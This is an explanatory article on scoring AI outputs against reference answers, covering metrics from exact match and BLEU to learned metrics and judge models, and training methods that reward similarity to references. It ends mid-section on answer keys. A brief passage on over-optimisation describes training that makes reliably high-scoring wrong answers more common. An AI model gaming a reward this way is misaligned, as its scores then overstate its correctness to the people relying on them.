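# Similarity to reference answers and correctness: why optimising for one does not secure the other

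## What a reference answer is and how outputs are scored against it

A reference answer is an answer that a person or a model has written in advance so that evaluators can compare an AI system's output with it. A translation test stores a human translation of each sentence, a summarisation test stores a human summary of each article, and a mathematics test usually stores only the final number. A rule or a model then scores the output against the reference. Such a rule is called a reference-based metric, and a benchmark's references make up its answer key.

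People score outputs against reference answers mostly because human checking is slow. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarisation contest, would take more than 3,000 hours of work. Once the references are written, a computer can score the same summaries in minutes and repeat the scoring whenever a system changes.

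People usually want to know whether an output is correct, meaning that it is right about its subject or does what the task requires, regardless of the reference. A score instead measures how close the output is to a particular text. Closeness and correctness tend to go together, because a good reference is correct and so is any output that repeats it, but an output can have one without the other. Suppose a system has to report the result of a clinical trial, and the reference is "The drug did not improve symptoms in the trial". The output "The drug did improve symptoms in the trial" is wrong, although it leaves out only one word. "Patients taking it got no better" is right, although it shares no words with the reference.

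### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives an output 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 if it isn't. In practice, evaluators clean both texts first. *BOS Summary* (2026), which scores models on the question-answering benchmark QuAC, converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. Both drug outputs still get 0 after this cleaning.

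Exact match suits short answers that have one natural form, but even then it can mark a correct answer wrong. The *Quasar* paper (2017), which describes a pair of question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost credit for typing "0" when the answer key had "zero".

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens (words, roughly) and counts how many the two have in common:

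P = shared tokens / tokens in the output

R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is called precision and R is called recall. All eight words of the incorrect sentence about the drug occur in the reference, so P is 8/8. The reference has nine words, so R is 8/9 and F1 is 0.94, or 0.92 if articles are removed before scoring. The correct sentence shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

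Many later benchmarks took exact match and F1 from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading comprehension test with over 100,000 questions. *SQuAD* also measured human performance. It took at least three human answers to each question and scored the second against the others as if it were a system's output. These second answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, so nearly a quarter of them did not exactly match any other answer to the same question. The mismatches came mostly from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and rarely from real disagreement.

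The usual remedy is to store several references and keep the best score over all of them, but the references may disagree about whether a question can be answered at all. *BOS Summary* applies QuAC's rule, which treats a question as unanswerable when at least half of its references are "cannot answer" and then gives a model credit only for abstaining. Whether a question counts as unanswerable therefore depends on a vote among annotators, who may be mistaken.

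### N-gram overlap

A bag of words does not record word order, which matters in longer outputs. N-gram overlap accounts for order by measuring the share of n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that an output has in common with the reference. The best-known metric of this kind is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation. It is based on the idea that the closer a translation is to a professional's, the better it is.

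BLEU starts from precision: of the n-grams in the output, how many also occur in the reference? Taken alone this is easy to fool. Against the reference "the cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a one-word precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that no n-gram earns credit more often than it occurs in the reference, and the score falls to 2/7. Precision also ignores whatever the output leaves out, which would favour very short outputs. A brevity penalty, BP, deals with that. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, write the whole formula as

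BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

where pₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words and the weights w are normally a quarter each, which makes the second factor a geometric mean. With c for the length of the output and r for that of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

For the wrong drug sentence, p₁ is 8/8. Of its seven two-word sequences, only "did improve" does not appear in the reference, so p₂ is 6/7. The missing word affects a larger share of the longer sequences, so p₃ is 4/6 and p₄ is 2/5. The geometric mean is 0.69, the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 9/8) or 0.88, and BLEU is 0.61. The right sentence scores 0, or slightly more if the software uses smoothing to avoid zeros.

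*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) uses a BLEU of 30 out of 100 as its threshold and supports that choice with a preliminary human evaluation of usability. The false sentence's score of 0.61, or 61 on that scale, is about twice the threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set and scores for single sentences vary a lot.

Summarisation has its own family of metrics, ROUGE, which leans towards recall, because a summary that omits the main point is a bad one. The variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), that is, the longest run of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and an output Y of n words, Lin defines

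R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where β sets how much recall counts for. The contest used a β so large that only recall mattered. The wrong drug sentence is, in its entirety, a subsequence of the reference, so P is 8/8, R is 8/9, and with β = 1 ROUGE-L is 0.94. The right sentence gets 0 again.

Lin gives an example in which the reference is "police killed the gunman". The summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" score the same on two-word overlap, because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L improves on this by scoring them 0.75 and 0.5, but the second summary still gets half marks despite reversing who killed whom.

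Metrics of this sort are still used. One is chrF, which compares runs of characters, whereas BLEU compares words. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), chrF was among the strongest metrics at WMT25, the 2025 edition of the field's yearly translation contest.

### Embeddings and learned metrics

The drug example is contrived, but the weakness it shows is well known. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second is close in meaning to the reference. METEOR, which also credits shared stems and synonyms from a list, ranks them the same way.

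BERTScore instead counts similar words as matches, not just identical ones, so "imported" can match "foreign". A neural language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each reference token, the metric finds the output token with the closest vector, measured by cosine similarity. Recall is the average similarity of these best matches. Precision is calculated the same way, starting from the output tokens, and the two combine into an F1 as before.

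It is less clear that this helps with the missing "not". Recall is an average over the reference's nine tokens, and "not" is only one of them. Leaving it out also shifts the vectors of neighbouring words, so the omission affects more than one token's score, but the formula gives a negation no more weight than any other word. Optional weighting by rarity would usually make things worse, because it gives a common word like "not" less weight than a rarer one like "symptoms".

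A learned metric goes further and learns from people what counts as quality. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on human judgements of translations. Their main design uses a multilingual model to turn the source sentence, the output and the reference into one vector each. A small network then predicts the human score from the output and reference vectors, and from the products and differences between the output vector and each of the other two. They trained on three kinds of judgement: ratings of adequacy, the amount of editing a translator needed to correct the output, and error annotations with penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical error. Training on the error annotations could make the metric penalise a dropped "not" as heavily as it should, provided that annotators marked such errors as critical and the network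 learned to detect them.

COMET agreed with human raters better than its predecessors did. The test measured how often a metric ranked two translations in the same order as the raters, using only pairs the raters had scored more than 25 points apart. For English to German, BLEU reached a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.248 and the best version of COMET 0.427. This means that BLEU ordered about 62% of the pairs as the raters did, and COMET about 71%. COMET still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, even though raters could easily tell the translations apart in quality.

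The reference still plays a large part in scoring. Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector out of the final step because it added almost nothing, and their intuition was that the most important information came from the reference. The COMET framework also has a reference-free version, which omits the reference from the input and estimates quality from the source and output, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains.

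### Judge models

The newest way to compare an output with a reference is to ask a language model. This judge model is given the question, the reference and the output, and is instructed to decide whether the two answers agree. It returns a verdict or a grade. A capable judge should score both drug sentences correctly, since it can recognise a paraphrase and a reversed meaning. It still makes mistakes, however, and even a judge that follows its instruction perfectly will reject the right answer if the reference is wrong.

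Judges can also work without a reference. GEMBA V2, one of the metrics in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, prompts a model with only the source and the translation and has it mark errors before rating the translation from 0 to 100. Whether references still add anything may depend on what is being scored. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them at scoring individual segments. The difference matters because scores are used at both levels.

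### Measuring, selecting, training

The oldest use of these scores is measurement. An evaluator averages them over a test set and ranks systems by the result. Scoring errors on single outputs do limited harm here if they affect all systems equally. For example, the ranking stays the same if every system loses the same few points for paraphrasing.

A system can also use scores to choose its output, by generating many candidates for one input and keeping the one that scores highest. In real use, new inputs have no reference, so developers rely on a substitute, such as a reference-free metric or minimum Bayes risk decoding, which treats the other candidates as references and keeps the candidate most similar to them on average. Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) warned that their preliminary automatic ranking of the WMT25 translation systems might favour systems that re-rank their outputs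 in these ways, and that a human evaluation would supersede it. It was therefore no longer safe to assume that scoring errors affect all systems equally.

Finally, developers can use scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a reward for each output, and an algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Chang and colleagues use BLEU as the reward. They sample several responses to a prompt, score each against the reference, and favour those that score above the group's average. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), common for mathematics and code, the reward depends on a verifier, which may be a suite of tests, a proof checker, a judge model or a rule that compares the final answer with a reference.

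Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of teaching a model from examples, involves no explicit score, but it optimises similarity too. The training data are prompts with reference answers. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out, training minimises

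loss = −[log π(w₁ | x) + log π(w₂ | x, w₁) + log π(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) + …]

where x is the prompt, w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference, and π is the model's probability. The loss falls only as the reference's own words become more likely.

The drug sentence shows that this loss doesn't reflect how much a word matters to the meaning. If the model gives "not" a probability of one half after "The drug did", the loss on that word is log 2, or about 0.69. If a few words later it gives "symptoms" and "complaints" a probability of one half each, the loss is again 0.69, even though those two words are near-synonyms and leaving out "not" would reverse the claim about whether the drug worked.

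Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the link to reinforcement learning exact. They rewrite the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training moves the model, as

gradient = −E[ (1/π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x) × r(x, y) ]

where E is the average over outputs y that the model itself might produce, and the reward r is 1 if y is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The weight 1/π(y | x) cancels the probability of sampling y, so all that survives of the average is the push towards the reference. Fine-tuning is then reinforcement learning with exact match as the reward, and with a weight that grows as the model finds the reference less likely. Wu and colleagues offer this as a theoretical lens, since nobody samples outputs during fine-tuning. A paraphrase such as "Patients taking it got no better" earns nothing under it directly, although a model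 that has learned from many references may well come to produce such sentences. What fine-tuning does to a model in practice is an empirical matter.

### Where score and correctness part

A false positive is a wrong output that the comparison accepts, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects. Most scores are graded, so these terms apply only once a threshold is set. In the drug example, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L each produce one false positive and one false negative at any sensible threshold, while exact match produces only the false negative.

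False negatives make a system look worse than it is and, in training, withhold reward from good answers. The harm from false positives depends heavily on how often the system is right, so a metric that is adequate for easy questions can be poor for hard ones. If a comparison accepts every right output and 5% of the wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong when the system is right 80% of the time, but about 31% are wrong when it is right 10% of the time.

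Either error can come from the reference. Imagine that the trial did find an improvement, and whoever wrote the reference misread the report. A word-for-word copy of the reference now scores 1 and is false. The sentence "The drug did improve symptoms in the trial" is now true, and exact match gives it 0. A reference can also be incomplete, with one acceptable answer stored where several exist, or just poor. Chang and colleagues tested how often BLEU picks the response that human users preferred from a pair. With references by strong models such as GPT-4o it did so over 72% of the time. With references by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, the figure was 60.9%, below the 65.1% that comes from always picking the longer response. (Preference isn't correctness, but it is hard to see why bad references would hurt the one and spare the other.)

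A perfect reference doesn't help if the comparison scores an output wrongly, as in the original drug example. This often happens in mathematics, because the same quantity can be written in many ways. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why BLEU agreed so poorly with reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) on mathematical questions.

Optimisation opens a further gap between score and quality because it favours outputs whose scores are too high. A score can be treated as quality plus an error. Across outputs picked at random, the errors may average out to zero, but the highest-scoring output of a hundred is likely to have a large favourable error as well as being good. Training repeats this selection many thousands of times and changes the model after each round, so any kind of wrong answer that reliably earns a high score becomes more common. Over-optimisation is the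 point at which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. A metric's good record in measurement is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as a reward.

People disagree about how much any of this matters in practice. Some think similarity to a good reference is close enough to correctness for most purposes and takes far fewer resources to measure than the alternatives. Others accept the approach but think today's references and comparisons are too faulty to rely on, and that better ones would close most of the gap between similarity and correctness. A third group thinks evaluators should check the answer itself, for instance by running the program or verifying the proof, instead of comparing it with a reference.

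## The case that similarity to a good reference is close enough to correctness

Papineni and colleagues at IBM, who published BLEU in 2002, based it on the premise that closeness to a professional translation means quality. They argued that the metric's errors on single sentences would largely cancel out over a whole test set, so the premise could hold even if BLEU scored some sentences wrongly.

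Suppose a metric's score for a single sentence is typically off by 20 points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over n sentences is 20/√n, which is 0.9 points for 500 sentences. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better can therefore use a metric that is inaccurate on individual sentences.

Papineni and colleagues tested this on Chinese news translated into English by three machine systems and two people. BLEU's scores for the five correlated at 0.99 with ratings by native English speakers and at 0.96 with ratings by native Chinese speakers. These correlations are very high, but they come from only five sets of translations that differed widely in quality. They are good evidence that BLEU could distinguish human translation from the machine translation of 2002, but weaker evidence that it could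 distinguish between two similar systems.

BLEU was also cheap and repeatable. Two laboratories that use the same software to score the same outputs against the same references get the same result, while two panels of human raters rarely do.

The argument holds only if the references are sound, wrong outputs are on average less similar to them than right outputs are, and nobody has tuned the outputs to the metric. A translation that drops a "not" is wrong but still very close to the reference. A defender of BLEU can reply that most bad translations in 2002 had garbled word order and mistranslated terms, which put them a long way from any professional version. Modern systems write fluently, so a larger share of their errors is probably small but serious, like a dropped "not".

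### BLEU and the preferences of chatbot users

The most surprising recent evidence for this view comes from chatbots, where one would expect BLEU to do badly because a request for advice or for a poem has no single right answer. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with users' preferences on about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. They had other language models write the references.

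With five references per question, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues report 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their main results, so BLEU trailed it by 1.4 or 3.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points at this sample size, so the order of the three is uncertain. Averaging BLEU with a reward model gave better agreement than either did alone, even with only one reference, so the two seem to measure different things.

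Agreement fell from over 72% to 60.9% when a very small model wrote the single reference, which fits the premise that references must be good. More surprisingly, single references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, gave only 69.5% agreement. Chang and colleagues attribute this to length. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the replies under comparison, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the gap in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. A reference can therefore be an excellent answer but a poor basis for comparison, because a long text contains many phrases that even a good short reply will not match.

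BLEU counts the phrases a reply shares with a reference and doesn't process their meaning. It can still capture some of the reply's quality, because facts and formatting affect the wording. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better reply scores 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the better reply shares the figure "6.1" and the headings for the two languages with the reference.

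Users vote for the reply they like and often can't check whether it is true, so none of this measures correctness directly. BLEU's 74.2% is only nine percentage points better than always choosing the longer reply. When Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 18,219 pairs sorted by subject, BLEU did well on writing and code and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. This counts against the view, because a reply in mathematics is usually either right or wrong, and users' votes are more likely to depend on correctness there.

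### BLEU as a reward

Training with BLEU as the reward seems to break the condition that nobody tunes outputs to the metric. A defender can answer that errors may average out in training too, since a model learns from thousands of scored outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger may make training plateau or collapse. This defence therefore depends on whether a model can find easy ways to raise its BLEU score without improving its answers. Earlier attempts to train on such metrics often produced worse text.

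Chang and colleagues tried again with modern models, in a method they call BLEUBERI. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public training set that came with reference answers. People had written 45% of the references and language models the rest. They trained on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's replies had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they used the same prompts and algorithm with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the references. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

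| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised the largest Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.7 points with BLEU and 6.1 with the reward model, while Llama did slightly better with BLEU. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B only to 35.3, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's score, and collecting extra references from four models for all 50,000 prompts cost about $352.

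Reinforcement learning takes many more training steps per pass through the data than fine-tuning does. When fine-tuning got the same number of steps, shown in the equal-steps column, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models. This weakens the case for BLEU as a reward, but it does little to weaken the wider claim about similarity, because fine-tuning also pulls the model towards the references. On these benchmarks, imitating good references for long enough matched or beat a reward model trained on human preferences.

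The choice of references also mattered a great deal here. In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts, the original references led to an average of 45.3 and Claude's to 42.4, but Gemini's led to only 34.6, barely above the untrained model. The reason is again probably length. The training set-up capped replies at 512 tokens, and Gemini's references averaged about 670, so the policy often couldn't have matched them in full. The method therefore depends on getting such details right, and using references from a strong model doesn't guarantee good results.

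A further problem is that a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, awarded all the benchmark scores. Language models wrote more than half of the references, and a judge of the same kind may give higher scores to replies that imitate their style. Chang and colleagues did have two people compare 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote each one. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good as its rival's in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators co-wrote the paper and they agreed only moderately, so this is a useful but small check on the judge.

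The result most relevant to correctness comes from a factuality test, and it counts against the fear that a BLEU reward produces fluent nonsense. Chang and colleagues tested the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on questions from three datasets, using VeriScore, an automatic tool that splits a reply into separate claims and searches the web for support for each. The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three datasets. On FreshQA its share was 63.9%, against 56.0% for the version trained with a reward model and 57.2% for the fine-tuned one, and its leads on LongFact and AskHistorians were smaller. On VeriScore's combined measure, which also requires a reply to contain enough supported claims, the BLEU-trained model led on LongFact and AskHistorians and was nearly level with the reward model's version on FreshQA (60.5 against 60.7).

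Chang and colleagues point out, though, that VeriScore doesn't check whether a reply answers the question. A reply can therefore get a good factuality score while failing completely as an answer. For example, when asked how old the world's oldest verified living person is, the BLEU-trained model names Kane Tanaka, gives a wrong date of birth and never states an age. VeriScore rejects the claim that she was still alive in October 2023 but accepts most of the other claims, including that she lived through the Great Depression and has seen many technological advances.

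### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Another version of the idea suits questions with short, definite answers, including the mathematical ones that BLEU handles badly. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after reasoning about the question, so the model's own answer is never compared with the reference.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. For a question x, the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y. Ordinary RLVR would compare y with the reference answer y*. VeriFree instead replaces y with y* and uses π(y* | x, z), the model's probability of writing y* after that question and reasoning, as the reward.

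If only one string counts as correct, this comes to the same thing on average as exact match. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected exact-match reward is

Σ π(y | x, z) × 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and 1{y = y*} is 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else. Every term but one vanishes. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the model would write the reference answer 30% of the time. Exact match pays 1 on three attempts in ten and nothing on the others, while VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree has removed the luck of which answer the model happened to sample, so the training signal has less variance.

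The gradient has two parts:

gradient = E[ π(y* | x, z) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z) ) ]

The term with z makes reasoning more likely the more probable it makes the reference. The term with y* trains the model to write the reference, as fine-tuning does, but weights each example by the probability the model already assigns to the reference after its reasoning. To show why that weight matters, Zhou and colleagues describe a model whose reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the reference is 6. Unweighted training would teach the model to write "6" straight after an argument for 7. VeriFree gives the example little weight because "6" is improbable after that reasoning.

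On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a specially trained judge model set the rewards. With smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other. These tests have an answer key, so their scores are better evidence of correctness than votes on chatbot replies, which depend on taste.

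VeriFree's reward stops matching the exact-match reward once the right answer can be written in several ways. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one piece of reasoning, the model would write "8/5" 40% of the time, "1.6" 50% of the time and something wrong 10% of the time. After another, it would write "8/5" 60% of the time and something wrong 40% of the time. VeriFree gives the first a reward of 0.4 and the second 0.6, although the first leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the second only 60%. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, and found only a slight improvement. But they had also restricted their main training data to answers of fewer than seven tokens, which leaves less room for rewording, so the problem could be worse with longer answers.

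Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, extended the method to longer references. A whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can make it very low. If the probabilities of three tokens are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five. RLPR uses the mean instead, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. It then subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded for answers it could have guessed anyway. In their tests, using the product instead of the mean as the reward lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

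The drawback of the mean is that it is no longer the chance of writing the right answer. For example, suppose the reference is "The drug did not improve symptoms in the trial" and the model gives each of the nine words a probability of 0.95. If its reasoning instead points to the opposite conclusion and the probability of "not" falls to 0.01, the product drops from 0.63 to 0.007, but the mean only drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question, so the better reasoning still scores higher here. But a few differences in the probabilities of the other words could outweigh the drop for "not".

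In practice, the probability reward seems to track correctness fairly well. Yu and colleagues had people mark sampled responses to 50 mathematical and 50 general questions as right or wrong, then measured how well each reward separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the general questions, a rule-based verifier scored 0.61, mainly because it rejected right answers in unfamiliar wording, and a trained judge model scored 0.69. The probability reward beat the judge by at least 20% on general questions and 2% on mathematics. The sample is small, but the study is one of the few that compare rewards directly with human judgements of correctness.

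The gains in training were more modest. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 with RLPR and 52.6 with rule-based rewards, up from 40.9 before training. RLPR's lead was larger on a Llama model, at 42.3 against 38.5. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree, and it scored 49.4, below the 52.0 it reached when trained with a judge. Zhou and colleagues had found that VeriFree matched or beat training with a judge on Qwen3 models, so the ranking of these methods apparently depends on the model and the set-up. Judge models also helped to grade the answers in Yu and colleagues' comparison, because matching scripts made too many mistakes on questions that weren't multiple choice.

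This method depends on the reference as heavily as exact match does, even though it makes no explicit comparison. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, use the same reward for models that locate objects in images, and explain why they score the reference and not the model's own answer. After a model reasons to an answer, its confidence in that answer mostly reflects agreement with its own reasoning, so rewarding that confidence would also reward confident mistakes. If the reference is wrong, the reward rises with the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

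Yu and colleagues go furthest in treating closeness as valuable in itself. They argue that a graded reward helps even in mathematics, where a rule can already separate right answers from wrong ones, because if the reference is "200", then "199" is generally a better answer than "1". Adding their reward to a rule-based one raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, from 50.0% to 49.0%. An answer of 199 may well come from sound reasoning with a slip at the end, which deserves some reward. But how good the answer itself is depends on the question, since 199 is nearly right as an estimate of a distance and no better than 1 as the number of a bus to catch.

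## The case for better references and better ways of comparing

Many failures of reference-based scoring have an obvious fix. If a comparison rejects "1.6" because the reference is "8/5", a programmer can add a rule that the two are equal. If a metric gives a good translation a low score because the reference uses different words, an evaluator can commission a second reference. Some people want evaluators to fix such faults instead of giving up references.

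Supporters of reference-based evaluation can also argue that a reference supplies information that a judge would otherwise have to work out. Finding the answer to a hard mathematics problem may take hours, but comparing another answer with it takes a moment.

### More references for each item

Suppose an evaluator adds "Patients taking it got no better" as a second reference for the drug trial, and keeps the better of an output's two scores. The right output, which used to score 0, now scores 1. The output that leaves out "not" still has a token F1 of 0.94. An extra reference can never lower an output's best score, so adding one this way reduces false negatives but not false positives. Averaging over the references can lower a score, but here it barely separates the right output (0.50) from the wrong one (0.47).

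Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*, tested the effect of extra references on scoring chatbot replies, where one message can have many good answers. They took 500 messages from Chinese social websites, generated 14 replies to each, and had five people rate every reply. They added ten good references one at a time. Agreement with the ratings rose for BERTScore and for a version of BLEU that scores a reply against each reference separately and keeps the best score. It didn't rise for the original BLEU, perhaps because BLEU was designed for whole test sets and is erratic on single replies.

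When Gao and colleagues used replies to unrelated messages as the last five references, agreement fell. When only the best score is kept, a single bad reference does harm. For example, if "I don't know" is one of the references, any system that replies "I don't know" gets full marks.

*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) measured the gain from using several references, on English news with four Czech translations of each sentence. Averaged over six metrics, the correlation with human raters (Kendall's tau, as in the test of COMET) was 0.154 with the best single reference and 0.166 with scores averaged over all four. The share of pairs in the right order therefore rose from about 57.7% to 58.3%, a small gain for four times the translation work. In a larger pool that included edited versions, most of the benefit came from the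 first seven references.

Collecting several references per sentence may still be worthwhile when a test set is small. Zouhar and Bojar cite work from 2013 which found that 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each were about as useful as 3,000 sentences with one. The smaller set needs at most 1,400 reference translations, fewer than half as many. But that work used an older kind of translation system, and in 2020 Freitag and colleagues disputed that extra references help to evaluate the best modern systems.

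### Better-written references

Zouhar and Bojar's four translations also differed in quality and price. Two came from ordinary agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and the most expensive from translation scholars who tried to produce the best possible Czech version. The average correlation was 0.129 and 0.141 using the ordinary agencies' references, 0.154 using the better agency's, and 0.147 using the scholars'.

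The scholars had often restructured sentences to read naturally in Czech, while the machine translations stayed close to the English, so even good machine translations looked unlike the reference. Gemini's long references caused a similar problem for BLEU. Zouhar and Bojar expect the scholars' version to become more useful as machine translation gets more fluent.

A cheaper option is to edit an existing reference. Professional editors raised the average correlation by 0.025 for the worst translation but by only 0.002 for the scholars' translation. Editors with no training in translation raised it by at least 0.011 for each of the four translations. Editing also lowered systems' scores. Their average BLEU was 37.1 against the better agency's translation and 31.0 against an edited version of it, so low scores are not a sign of a bad reference.

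The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of reference. The learned metric COMET-22 reached a correlation of 0.189 with the worst reference, while BLEU reached only 0.109 with its best one. Even a version of COMET that used no reference reached 0.171. On this evidence, an evaluator with a limited budget should replace BLEU before paying for better reference translations. But the evidence covers only one language pair and translation systems from 2020, and later results are less favourable to learned metrics.

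### What references added at WMT25

The WMT25 evaluation task tested metrics on 14 language pairs with human references. Lavie reports two measures of agreement with human raters. For whole systems, a metric scores well if it agrees with the raters on which of two systems is better, with similar statistical confidence. For single translations, the measure is roughly the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric ranks in the same order as the raters.

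Two of the metrics, TASER and MetricX-25, came in versions with and without references, which allows a fairly direct comparison. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and MetricX-25 is a language model trained on human ratings. YiSi-1 compares embeddings, much as BERTScore does.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
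| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The reference improved both metrics on both measures, which supports the organisers' conclusion that "references still help". TASER benefited mostly on single translations. GPT-4.1 without a reference tied for first place in ranking whole systems with the version of TASER that had one.

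The advantage on single translations is real, but scores on this task are low overall. The organisers included a deliberately handicapped metric that scores a translation without the source text or a reference. It scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, so none of the metrics was much better at this than one with no information about what the translation was supposed to say.

Another surprise is that YiSi-1 and chrF beat learned metrics on single translations. The organisers couldn't fully explain this, but point out that the texts were harder and longer than in earlier years and covered more languages. For whole systems, part of the explanation is that some developers had tuned their systems to learned metrics. When the organisers left out systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU.

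The quality of the references mattered too. In five language pairs, human raters placed the professional reference above every machine translation. In three others it ranked near the middle, such as between 9th and 12th of 21 in Czech to German. BLEU's agreement with human judgements of whole systems was 0.151 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the five with strong ones, and YiSi-1's was 0.163 lower. The drop was only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text.

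Several judge models that saw no references did better in the three language pairs with weak references, by as much as 0.20, so the references can't explain their improvement. The target languages in these pairs are Russian, Chinese and German, which language models probably know better than Estonian or Icelandic, two of the languages in the other group. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality, although the fall for overlap metrics is more striking if these three languages were easier to judge.

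If machine translations already beat some professional references, edited machine output may make a better reference than a fresh human translation. The WMT26 organisers (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. References are optional, and some language pairs will probably have none.

A reference made by editing a system's output may favour that system and any other that writes similarly. The worst of Zouhar and Bojar's four references appears to have consisted largely of edited output from one of the systems under test. Editing works well when each system's output is compared with its own edited version, because every difference is then a change that an editor thought was needed. But a person then has to edit every system's output, which brings back much of the work that references were supposed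 to save.

### Checked answer keys and equivalence rules

In mathematics, repair means checking the answer key and making the comparison recognise equivalent notations.

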